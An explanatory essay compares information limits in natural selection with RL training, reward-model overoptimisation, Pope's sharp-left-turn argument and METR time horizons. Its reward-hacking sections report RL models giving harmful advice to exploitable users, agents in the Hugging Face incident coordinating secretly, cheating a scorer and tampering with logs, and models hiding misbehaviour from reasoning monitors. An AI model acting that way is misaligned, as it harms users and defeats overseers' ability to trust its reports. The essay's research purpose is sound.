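Repeated sampling can't fully settle whether RL only draws out abilities the base model already has, because a base model that tries often enough will sometimes reach the right answer by luck. Random guessing on an AIME problem would produce the right answer at least once in 64 tries about 6% of the time. A language model also gives some probability, however tiny, to any text, so in a trivial sense every ability is already there. The claim that RL only draws out existing abilities therefore needs a limit on how rare a behaviour can be in the base model and still count as an existing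 ability.

RL can also give a model an ability it effectively lacked, by making it more reliable at steps it could sometimes do already. Suppose a proof needs ten steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It would complete the proof about once in 10 billion attempts. If RL on easier problems raised the success rate of each step to 90%, the model would complete the proof about 35% of the time.

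In runs the size of those in these experiments, most of the improvement probably comes from drawing out behaviours the base model already produces. This is less certain to hold for much longer runs, because a run can start with behaviours that are common in the base model and use them to reach others that the base model would almost never have produced.

### How fast natural selection accumulates information

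Biologists have similarly asked how many bits natural selection can add to a species' genes in one generation. J. B. S. Haldane showed that the number of deaths needed to replace one gene variant with another doesn't depend on how strong selection is. Stronger selection finishes sooner but kills more individuals in each generation. Kimura later pointed out that this number of deaths is an exact measure of the information gained, as *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) explains. Without selection, a variant carried by one individual in 1,024 has a 1 in 1,024 chance of spreading to everyone. If selection guarantees that the variant spreads, it adds log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits.

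*Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (Kimura, 1961) estimated the rate at which selection accumulates information. Kimura put the loss of fitness involved in replacing old variants at 0.199 per generation, and divided this by the natural logarithm of 2 to get 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that the ancestors of today's higher animals had accumulated about 100 million bits since the start of the Cambrian period, 500 million years ago. That is only 12.5 megabytes, which shows that a small amount of information can have large effects if selection puts it in the right place.

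In 1995, R. P. Worden argued that the selection pressure on a trait limits how fast information about it can build up, typically to a small fraction of a bit per generation. Yudkowsky gives a simple version of the argument in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. If two parents have 16 children and the population stays the same size, only two of the children can replace them. Eliminating seven eighths of the possibilities provides 3 bits of information. According to a summary of the debate on the forum LessWrong, the whole species shares those 3 bits in Worden's account, however many couples it contains. The summary also mentions a computer simulation whose results didn't seem to match.

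The physicist David MacKay got much higher rates in 1999 and again in a 2003 textbook. In his model, each position in the genome is either right or wrong, and fitness is the number of right positions. A population can gain up to about 1 bit per generation through asexual reproduction and on the order of √G bits through sexual reproduction, where G is the size of the genome.

The square root comes from how much random genomes vary. In a population with random genomes of a million positions, an average of 500,000 positions are right, with a standard deviation of 500, which is half the square root of a million. If only the better half of the population reproduces, the parents average about 400 more right positions than the whole population, and so do their offspring. Sex keeps the population varied enough for selection to add nearly as many in the next generation. Worden replied that his own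 limit still holds, because the value of one gene in real organisms depends on many others, so fitness doesn't simply add up.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They measure information as the KL divergence between what evolution would produce with selection and what it would produce without it. In each generation, this can increase by at most

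k · N · C

N is the population size. k is 1 for asexual species, and 2 for sexual ones if selection acts on both parents. C, the cost of selection, is the average of w · log₂ w over the population, where w is relative fitness. In the earlier example, half the beetles had a fitness of 1.5 and half had 0.5, so C is about 0.19. With 10,000 beetles, selection could add at most about 1,900 bits per generation without sex and 3,800 with it.

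This limit is much looser than Kimura's or Worden's because both left out chance. Suppose one organism in a population of 100 carries a useful variant. If only that organism reproduces, the variant spreads to everyone in one generation. The gain is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, but the cost C is also 6.6, so selection gains 1 bit per unit of C. Much weaker selection, which only slightly improves the variant's chance of eventually spreading, can gain up to 100 bits per unit of C. Strong selection is less efficient because much of it goes into making the variant spread faster.

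Weak selection has very little effect at any one position in a genome, but the effects add up across many positions. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 organisms with 1,000 positions each. Selection maintained less than a tenth of a bit of information at each position, but 88 bits in total.

| Estimate | Main assumptions | Bits per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Kimura, 1961 | Selection replaces variants at a standard rate; no chance | About 0.29 |
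| Worden, 1995 | Selection pressure on a trait limits information about it; no chance | Typically a small fraction of 1 |
| MacKay, 2003, asexual | Fitness adds up across positions; variation comes from mutation | Up to about 1 |
| MacKay, 2003, sexual | Fitness adds up across positions; sex mixes genes | On the order of √G |
| Hledík and colleagues, 2022 | Any pattern of fitness, in a finite population | At most N · C, or 2N · C with sex |

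The limit in the last row resembles the limit on RL in that both rise with the number of trials. The limit for a population is the number of parents times the information in each choice of a parent, and the limit for RL is the number of attempts times the information in each reward.

Kimura's and Ord's totals can't be compared directly because they measure different things. Kimura counted information that ended up in the genome, whereas Ord counted what the training text could have taught a perfect learner, most of it about wording. On Ord's figures, GPT-4's pretraining offered about 30 trillion bits, 300,000 times Kimura's total for the past 500 million years. A fair comparison would apply the same definition to both. For RL, that could mean training many copies of a model with real rewards and many with random ones, then measuring how much the two groups differ.

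### Information, distance and behaviour

The selection in a training run can look strong or weak depending on whether we measure how much information the run received, how far the model moved, or how much its behaviour changed, because none of these reliably predicts the others.

If a developer decided every reward by flipping a coin, each reward would still be worth 1 bit by the formula above and the weights would change at every step, but none of the information would be about the task. The model would change at random, much as a population does under genetic drift. KL divergence can also be misleading as a measure of selection, because it is the same for choosing the best of 16 responses as for choosing the worst. An important change in behaviour can also involve very few tokens. A model that learned to answer "yes" instead of "no" when it considered whether to delete a user's files might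 have changed one token in 10,000.

We can't tell how much selection went into a system by examining the finished product. A common way to measure the information that selection has put into a genome is to count the positions where any change would do harm and assign 2 bits to each, since DNA has four letters. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) shows that this method can fail badly when every position affects the value of every other. In its model, a population that starts with a random genome of 5 million positions acquires only about 17 helpful mutations before it reaches a local peak, where any change to a single position would do harm. The method therefore gives 10 million bits, even though selection changed at most about 17 positions. Similarly, even if altering almost any of a network's weights would make it fail, that wouldn't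 mean training had optimised each one individually.

A developer that announces a run with "ten times as much RL" could mean ten times as many episodes or episodes ten times as long. More episodes would raise the ceiling on information from training tenfold, while longer ones would use about ten times as much computation and leave the ceiling unchanged. In either case, the distance the model moved would also depend on any KL penalty, and the change in its behaviour would depend on what the base model could nearly do already.

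## What happens when the pressure is raised

If a developer trains a model on ten times as many RL episodes, the reward will usually go up. Whether the model also gets better at what the developer wants depends on the proxy, and a proxy that worked well in a short run can fail in a long one.

### Why a proxy works at first

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A model has five possible responses to a task. Each response has a true value and gets a score from a scorer, which is the proxy.

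| Response | How often the model gives it | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.1 | 1 |

The scorer ranks the three common responses correctly. It badly overrates d and e, but they make up only 4% of the model's outputs, so a developer who checked the scorer on ordinary outputs would probably be satisfied with it. Suppose the developer then uses best-of-n sampling with increasing n.

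| n | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Eight draws usually include a c and usually don't include a d or an e, so selection mostly replaces bad responses with good ones. With 64 draws, a d or an e turns up 93% of the time and is selected whenever it does. The score rises throughout, so someone who watched only the score would see nothing wrong.

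Not every error in a proxy has this effect. If the scorer added the same bonus to every response, it would still rank them correctly, and no amount of selection would do harm. Random error is also fairly mild. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) analyses the case where the score is the true value plus independent noise and both follow bell curves. If the true value and the noise vary equally, a response that scores 4 points above average has an expected true value only 2 points above average. The expected true value still rises with the score, however strong the selection.

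The true value falls only if the scorer is less reliable on the responses that strong selection finds. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were better throughout the reward model's training data, it may learn that longer is always better, and a heavily optimised model will then write far more than anyone wants to read. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), gives the same explanation for reward models in general. Strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were scarce in the reward model's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

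### The 2022 experiment

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, wanted to measure the rise and fall of the true reward. Collecting enough human judgements would have been very expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. This "gold" model judged 100,000 pairs of responses. The team trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these judgements and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a version of GPT-3 against each proxy, using either best-of-n or RL, and tracked the gold score.

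It rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these two curves fitted the gold score R well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

RL: R = d(α − β ln d)

In the best-of-n curve, α is how steeply the true reward rises at the start, and β is how strongly the curve bends down. Both changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and larger proxies had a smaller β, so the team could predict how high the true reward would peak for a proxy of a given size. The RL curve is infinitely steep at d = 0, and the team says it probably fails there.

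"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its best-of-n curve using data only up to n = 1,000. The curve then predicted the results for values of n up to 60,000. This was a real test, because the prediction came before the data. But taking 60 times as many samples raised KL only from about 6 nats to about 10, and d from about 2.4 to 3.2, because KL grows with the logarithm of n.

RL moves a model much faster than best-of-n does, because each step starts where the last one ended. In these runs KL grew roughly as the square of the number of steps, so d, the square root of KL, grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Ten times as many steps could therefore take a model ten times as far along the curve, unless a KL penalty slowed it. RL also needed much more KL than best-of-n to get the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare how much different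 methods have optimised.

The team also compared two sizes of the model being optimised. The larger one, with 6 billion parameters, started with better answers and gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion. The true reward of both peaked at almost the same KL, although a more capable model might be expected to exploit the proxy sooner. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models were very weak by present standards.

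### What the early part of the curve would suggest

An early trend can mislead badly. For example, on the best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true reward is d − 0.25d². Suppose a researcher has measured it only at d = 0.5, where it is about 0.44, and at d = 1, where it is 0.75.

The researcher could draw a straight line from the starting point through the last measurement. But the second half of the movement brought less improvement than the first, so a more careful researcher might fit a power law, which allows for diminishing returns.

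| d | n needed | True reward | Straight-line forecast | Power-law forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 6 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | About 150 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.29 |
| 3 | About 22,000 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.76 |
| 4 | About 24 million | 0 | 3.00 | 2.20 |

The true reward peaks at d = 2 and is back to zero at d = 4, where the optimised model is no better than the one the developer started with. Both researchers predict that it will still be rising. Neither has made a mistake with the data, since the true reward does rise at every point up to d = 1.

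A researcher who knew the right kind of curve could calculate α and β from the two measurements and find the peak. But the answer is very sensitive to error. Measuring 0.80 instead of 0.75 at d = 1 would put the calculated peak at about 3.2, and measuring 0.70 would put it at 1.5.

It is also hard to tell from data which kind of curve is right. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and measured success by how often GPT-4 preferred the results. The RL curve fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, like the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The choice between them matters mostly outside the range of the data. If both curves peak at d = 2, the quadratic returns to zero at d = 4 and the RL curve at about 5.4.

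### How much reward a given change can buy

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, ask what the best possible training method could achieve. They consider training that maximises the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the base model. λ is the price of moving away from the base model, so a smaller λ means stronger pressure. The ideal trained model multiplies the base model's probability for each response by e^(r/λ), where r is the response's reward, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Their theorem gives the improvement for any one prompt:

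gain in average reward = λ · [KL(trained, base) + KL(base, trained)]

There are two terms because KL divergence depends on which model's responses it averages over. Their sum is the Jeffreys divergence.

The proof uses the factor by which training multiplies each response's probability. The logarithm of this factor is r/λ minus a constant. Its average over the trained model's responses is KL(trained, base), and its average over the base model's responses is −KL(base, trained). Subtracting the second average from the first cancels the constant, so the two KL terms add up to the gain divided by λ.

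Earlier researchers had described the gain as growing with the square root of KL. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say this is only an upper bound, which even ideal training may not reach, and claim to have disproved it as a description of the actual gain. They are right that it isn't a general law. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the base model is right half the time, the average reward can rise by at most 0.5. Ideal training approaches that limit as KL approaches 0.69 nats, and more KL adds nothing further. But if the base model's rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the new formula gives a gain of exactly σ√(2KL), which is the old rule. How the gain grows with KL depends on how rewards vary among the base model's responses, so KL alone isn't enough to predict it.

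The paper also shows how to estimate the gain before any training. The gain equals the covariance, over the base model's responses, between the reward r and e^(r/λ)/E[e^(r/λ)], where E is the average over those responses. This is the first term of the Price equation, with e^(r/λ) as fitness. A developer can therefore sample responses from the base model, score them, and calculate what ideal training would achieve at any λ. In tests, about a thousand samples per prompt were usually enough, but the estimate converged more slowly when λ was small. Under strong pressure, the gain depends on the rarest high-scoring responses, and a sample of 10,000 will probably contain none of a kind that occurs once in a million.

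Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared this ideal with real methods on two tasks. A 1-billion-parameter model summarised Reddit posts, and a 7-billion-parameter model learned to respond safely to prompts that invited harmful answers. Best-of-n, with n up to 10,000, came close to the limit at every level of KL. PPO and GRPO, a related RL method that compares several responses to the same prompt, fell well short even after extensive tuning. A better RL algorithm might therefore get much more reward from the same KL, and a curve fitted to today's algorithms would not predict its results.

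This is consistent with the falling curves of 2022, because the theorem describes the reward that training maximises, while those curves show the true reward when training maximises a proxy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues find that an error in a proxy's score for a response changes the response's probability through a factor of e^(error/λ). Overrating a response by 1 point therefore boosts it by a factor of 2.7 when λ is 1, and by a factor of about 150 when the pressure is raised by lowering λ to 0.2.

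Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much pressure a proxy can take, given the data that went into it. In their model, true rewards follow a bell curve, and the developer learns about them only from M comparisons between pairs of responses. No method can then gain more than

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the limit on KL and p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the second quantity, more pressure can't bring any further gain, because the comparisons hold no more information to exploit. More comparisons raise this ceiling extremely slowly. If p is 1, a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about 8 trillion to double it.

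They tested this with an updated version of the 2022 experiment. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons for training proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest true reward that best-of-n reached grew roughly with √(ln M), which accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. When the team added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the figure fell to about 95% to 96%. For the smallest proxy, ln M without the square root fitted about as well, so there is better evidence that the peak rises very slowly than there is for the exact formula. The team used responses it had already sampled from one fixed model and did no RL.

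### Changing the weights, the selection or the prompt

Developers can also apply pressure without RL, by choosing the best of many responses or by repeatedly revising a model's instructions and keeping the versions that score best. Wahi compares these approaches with training the weights, and argues that none is safest in general. In one real system, a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that an AI judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt included wording that the judge tended to accept. The system's job was to identify defects, and its precision at this didn't change.

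Wahi extends the five-response example to all three methods, representing each with a formula. The formula for weight training allows flexible changes to the probabilities, while the one for prompting can shift them only in one fixed direction and by a limited amount. With the scorer from the table above, the average true value under weight training peaks at about 0.67 and falls to 0.40 at the strongest setting Wahi tried. Under selection, it peaks at 0.68 and falls towards 0.10. Prompting does best at full strength, ending at 0.60, because it can't shift the probabilities far enough to concentrate them on the rare bad responses.

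Wahi then changes the scorer so that its largest error is on response a, which is worthless and very common. Weight training and selection now make the model worse from the start. Prompting no longer protects against this, and at full strength the true value is only 0.04. Limiting how far a method can move a model helps only when the proxy's errors are far from the model's starting behaviour.

Another of Wahi's examples shows that the distance a model moves can be a poor guide to whether it is exploiting its scorer. The model is equally likely to choose each of three worthless outputs, one of which the scorer overrates. One change moves the model by 0.28 nats and makes the overrated output rarer. Another moves it by only 0.013 nats but exploits the scorer by making the overrated output more common.

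A small KL divergence still guarantees a limit on how much the scorer's average error can change. If the errors all lie within a range of M points, a divergence of K nats can change the average by at most M√(K/2). With M = 1, the limit is 0.1 at 0.02 nats. At 2 nats it is 1, which is the whole range, so it no longer rules anything out.

### Reward hacking during RL

In the experiments so far, the proxy's errors mostly produced worse answers. RL can also teach a model to deceive or manipulate people if that earns reward. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on reward hacking in the RL environments the company uses for its own models. According to *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), this hacking caused misalignment well beyond the original tasks, both on safety tests and in realistic work as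 an agent. Several remedies helped, including more varied safety training and "inoculation prompting", in which developers tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable. Eshuijs and colleagues note that such studies use closed models and include few details of the training, so other researchers can't easily check whether the results hold for other models.

Their own study used 11 open chat models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. In each of three settings, another AI model played the users and rewarded responses according to how satisfied a user would be. Half the users were "gameable", meaning they would reward advice that harmed them. For example, a 23-year-old aspiring fashion model asked whether to take up smoking to stay thin. After training, one chat model replied, "Go for it!", but it gave sensible advice to a tired parent who asked about smoking to relieve stress.

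Each run had 300 steps and about 3,000 scored responses, and the team repeated each run three times. A separate AI judge rated how harmful the responses were. The team measured reward hacking by how much worse a model treated gameable users than other users at the worst point in training. The table shows the correlation between the models' ranking by size and their ranking on this measure.

| Setting | What the model could exploit | Correlation with model size |
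|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | Users whom the prompt describes as easily persuaded | −0.84 |
| General advice | Users whose tone shows that they want approval | +0.81 |
| Political questions | Users who want to hear their own views | +0.72 |

Larger models were less harmful as therapists and more harmful in the other two roles. Someone who had tested only the therapy chatbot could have concluded that larger models are less prone to reward hacking. To find the cause, the team changed the general-advice setting step by step until it resembled the therapy one. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and harm. The link came close to reversing only when the team also described users' vulnerability in the prompt and removed the differences in writing style. The larger models were apparently better both at following an explicit hint to be careful and at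 detecting when a user wanted to hear a particular answer.

The effect of model size reversed between settings, though the paper's title describes safety training as the factor whose effect depends on the setting. The team tested the effect of safety training only with the therapy chatbot, by running the same RL on two base models that hadn't had any. Both became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size as the base models showed little or no harm. This supports the team's view that safety training protects a model by making harmful responses rare, so that RL seldom has one to reinforce.

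That protection can fail later in training. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model treated both kinds of user alike for the first half of its training as a therapist, but then the difference rose sharply and exceeded that of the two smaller Qwen models. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models also started from zero but stayed far less harmful. A developer could not have told from the early behaviour of these three larger models which one was about to change. Six of the seven safety benchmarks checked did not consistently predict harm either. The seventh, which measures a model's tendency to agree with users, predicted harm well only in the general-advice setting.

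Anthropic observed that reward hacking didn't rise significantly when it greatly increased RL for Claude Opus 4.6. This is useful evidence about that increase, and it comes from a far more capable model than any in this experiment. But it is weak evidence about the next increase, because the Qwen model would also have shown no significant rise at any time in the first half of its run.

### The Hugging Face incident

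In 2022, Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could deliberately manipulate the reward model, which their own models were too weak to do. The group of OpenAI agents behind the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion tried to manipulate a scorer much more directly. They were working in separate sandboxes on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, when they began to communicate through an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, reports that within four hours they found a way to cheat on any task in the test. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheating, and even tried to tamper with logs.

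METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt, from the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

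This shows that capable agents will sometimes put great effort into defeating the system that scores them. It doesn't show how that tendency changes with training, because nobody varied the selection pressure. To find out, OpenAI would have to give the same test to versions of the model trained with different amounts of RL and compare how often each version attacked the scorer.

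## Why a trained system can be a stronger optimiser than its training

The information that goes into making a system limits how much its makers can specify about it, but not what the system can work out or learn afterwards. RL could therefore produce a very powerful optimiser even though a pass-or-fail reward gives a model at most one bit per attempt.

### A short program and a long search

A lock with 40 switches has 1.1 trillion possible settings. If only one of them opens it, opening it counts as 40 bits on Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power. A program that tries every setting in turn might be 200 characters long, or 1,600 bits. At a billion tries a second, it would open the lock in about nine minutes on average, and 1,000 such locks, each with a different setting, in about six days. Opening them all counts as 40,000 bits, 25 times the length of the program. The program finds the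 settings by testing them on the locks, so nobody has to write them into it.

The search still needs time and some way to recognise success. With 80 switches the program would be almost the same, but it would take about 19 million years on average. If each switch clicked when it reached the right position, a program that detected the clicks could open the 80-switch lock in about 80 tries. An outer process can therefore make a search procedure much more powerful by adding only a few lines to it.

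### What genes supply and what a brain learns

The human genome has about 3 billion letters. At 2 bits each, it can hold 6 billion bits, far more than the 100 million that Kimura thought selection had accumulated. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections between its cells. Storing even one bit for each connection would take over 16,000 times the genome's capacity.

So genes can't specify a brain connection by connection. They contain instructions for growing a brain that learns, and experience and chance determine much of the remaining wiring. We don't know how much of the brain's capacity a person fills in a lifetime, so the 16,000 doesn't measure how much more a person knows than the genes contain. But people do learn things that no genome contains, such as French and calculus.

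### Pope's account of human culture

This difference between genes and learning is central to Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly leap, as human abilities did on an evolutionary timescale. Pope thinks the human leap had a specific cause.

In most animal species, nearly everything a generation learns is lost when it dies. Humans use language, imitation and teaching to pass on part of what they learn. Their children can start from that knowledge and add to it, so learning accumulates across generations even if genes don't change.

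Pope estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Suppose a brain makes two learning updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. One brain then makes roughly 1.2 billion updates while evolution makes one. If only 1 in 10,000 of these contributes something lasting to culture, that is still about 120,000 updates per generation, which Pope rounds down to 100,000.

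The calculation treats one brain update as equal to one generation of natural selection. Pope thinks this, if anything, underrates the brain, which probably uses a better learning method. But estimates of how much information selection can add per generation differ enormously. One guess is that each of the 120,000 lasting updates adds one bit.

| Estimate of selection's speed | Bits per generation | Culture's advantage |
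|---|---|---|
| Kimura's rate | 0.29 | About 400,000 times |
| Hledík and colleagues' limit, for 10,000 people under selection as strong as in the beetle example | 3,800 | About 30 times |
| MacKay's rate for sexual species, with 3 billion positions | 55,000 | About 2 times |

The last two rows are closer to upper limits on what human evolution achieved than to estimates of it, so they probably understate the real advantage. Still, the figure of 100,000 is very uncertain.

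The fraction that survives in culture is also an assumption, and the result is proportional to it. If the fraction were one in a billion, culture would gain about one update per generation and have no advantage in Pope's terms. Growth also depends on how much knowledge culture retains. If each generation lost a tenth of what it inherited, the total would stop growing once it reached ten times what one generation adds. Pope also counts only one brain, though a generation contains many. Multiplying by the population would exaggerate the total, because most brains learn much the same things.

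Pope's explanation would hold even if the true number were much smaller than his. Lifetime learning was already fast, but almost everything learned was lost, so even an imperfect way of passing it on could have dramatically changed the pace of progress.

### Weights as stored learning

Pope argues that AI training doesn't waste learning in this way. Genes build a learner, whereas training writes what a network learns directly into its weights. The closest counterpart to a genome is the code that specifies the network's structure and training algorithm. To copy evolution, a developer would have to train millions of networks from scratch, delete them all, make one small change to the code and start again.

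Developers have tried milder versions of this. Pope mentions a method that searches for starting weights from which a network can learn new tasks quickly. Its inner loop of learning used 10 to 40 times more computation than the outer loop that adjusted the starting weights, which is far less than a billion times more. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner loop, or the whole of it, and got about the same performance.

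Developers often train a new model from scratch and so lose the computation used to train the old one. But Pope points out that each leading model uses several times as much computation as the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used about 11% as much as the newest one. Recovering that computation would help a little, but it wouldn't produce anything like the human leap.

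Pope thinks AI progress could become very fast if AIs contributed to AI research or sought out new training data for themselves, but he claims that human evolution provides no evidence about either possibility.

### Learning in context and long reasoning

Critics reply that Pope has overlooked a faster kind of learning. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it answers, but it can still learn from its context, the text it is processing. If a user explains the rules of an invented card game, a good model can often play by them immediately, while gradient descent might need many examples to teach the same game. If a model could accumulate knowledge in context and keep using it, its abilities might grow much faster than its developers could update the weights.

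Pope thinks learning in context and learning by training the weights are about equally fast, to within a factor of ten. He expects learning in context to work best in situations that resemble the training data. For example, a model trained only on text can classify images from a few examples written out as text, but does so very badly, while training its weights on images can make it good at this. He says his billion-fold figure refers to the brain's basic learning rule, whose counterpart in AI is gradient descent. On that view, learning in context corresponds to the thinking that a trained brain does, so it isn't a new, unused level of learning.

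I think this disagreement is partly about memory. What a model learns in context is normally lost when the session ends, much as an animal's knowledge is lost when it dies.

 

A system can get round this by saving notes that later sessions read, or by leaving messages for other copies, as the agents did before the Hugging Face intrusion. Such notes do for a model roughly what culture does for people. How much they can help depends on how much useful knowledge fits in them, and on whether the model can use it as well as it uses the knowledge in its weights.

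Another reply concerns reasoning models, which became common after Pope wrote. If a developer collects 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each before changing the weights, the model produces 10 million tokens between updates, so a great deal of thinking happens within each step of the outer process. This looks more like evolution's two levels than anything Pope discussed, although a token isn't equivalent to a brain update and no single attempt runs for more than 10,000 tokens.

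Training can also act on the reasoning. When an attempt succeeds, RL makes the tokens of both its reasoning and its final answer more likely. Some of what the model worked out therefore goes into its weights, whereas nothing a rabbit learns about foxes goes into its genes. The model also keeps its existing knowledge when it starts the next attempt. Developers can even score the reasoning, though models have responded to penalties by misbehaving without mentioning it there. Developers would find it much harder to judge what to reward if models reasoned in internal numbers instead of words.

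Long reasoning therefore doesn't recreate the waste that Pope thinks made the human leap possible. But with long reasoning, a model does much of its problem-solving after training has set its weights, and developers can increase the amount it does then without training it further.

### Thinking for longer and training for longer

Inference compute is the computation a model uses when it runs. In November 2025, Ord compared its effects with those of RL compute in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, starting from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME problems, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

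Scores rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute, and Ord judged the slope for RL to be half that for inference. RL would therefore need twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, so a gain that takes 100 times more inference compute would take about 10,000 times more RL compute. The rounded scores give a figure nearer 4,000, because the result is sensitive to small differences in slope. Across the earlier model and OpenAI's later o3, scores rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold, which fits Ord's estimate fairly well.

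RL can also help a model make better use of inference. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model it was probably based on, and found that RL had improved the score slightly for answers of the same length. Most of the gain came from the new model's ability to make good use of answers about 30 times longer.

Ord thinks RL improved models for little extra compute only because developers started with so little of it. Raising RL from 1% to 10% of the compute used for pretraining adds about 9% to total training compute. But once RL matches pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. He estimates that RL would need about a million times more compute to match the jump from one numbered GPT model to the next, which isn't feasible at that scale. He expects most further gains from reasoning to require longer answers that use more compute.

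Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, agrees that more inference often buys more than extra RL on tasks a model can already solve. But it advises treating the 10,000 figure "with a grain of salt". Ord read his slopes off a few points, and the original charts had no numbers on their compute axes. (He also used a later version that does show relative compute, so this second complaint has less force.)

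A more serious problem is that the slope depends on the RL method. Epoch AI cites experiments in which one method's scores rose more than twice as steeply as those of GRPO. Doubling the slope in Ord's comparison would reduce his factor of 10,000 to 100. The experiments show that the ratio isn't fixed, but they used far less compute than o1 or o3, so they don't show that OpenAI could have achieved a slope that steep.

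Epoch AI also expects long answers to become cheaper. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost fell by about two thirds.

None of these criticisms affects the observation that the same weights can score 20% or 80% depending on how long the model runs. A measure of the training that produced those weights would be the same in both cases.

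### Measuring what the system can do

A more direct way to find out how powerful a system is would be to give it tasks and see which it can complete. METR does this with its time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying people to do it. It then runs an AI agent on the tasks several times and fits a curve to the results:

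chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, k is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If h is 2 hours and k is 1, the agent should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

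From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every six or seven months, and progress has been faster since. In November 2026 METR released new results, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes as evidence about models' ability to do AI research. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

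Individual figures are much less certain than the trend. At the start of 2026, METR's suite had 228 tasks, only 31 of which take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). When Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite. Choices in the analysis also matter more as models approach the top of the range. In March, correcting a modelling mistake lowered METR's estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

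Equal multiples of human time may also not add equal difficulty for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Increasing an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Rapid doubling of horizons could partly reflect models passing through a range where difficulty hardly changes.

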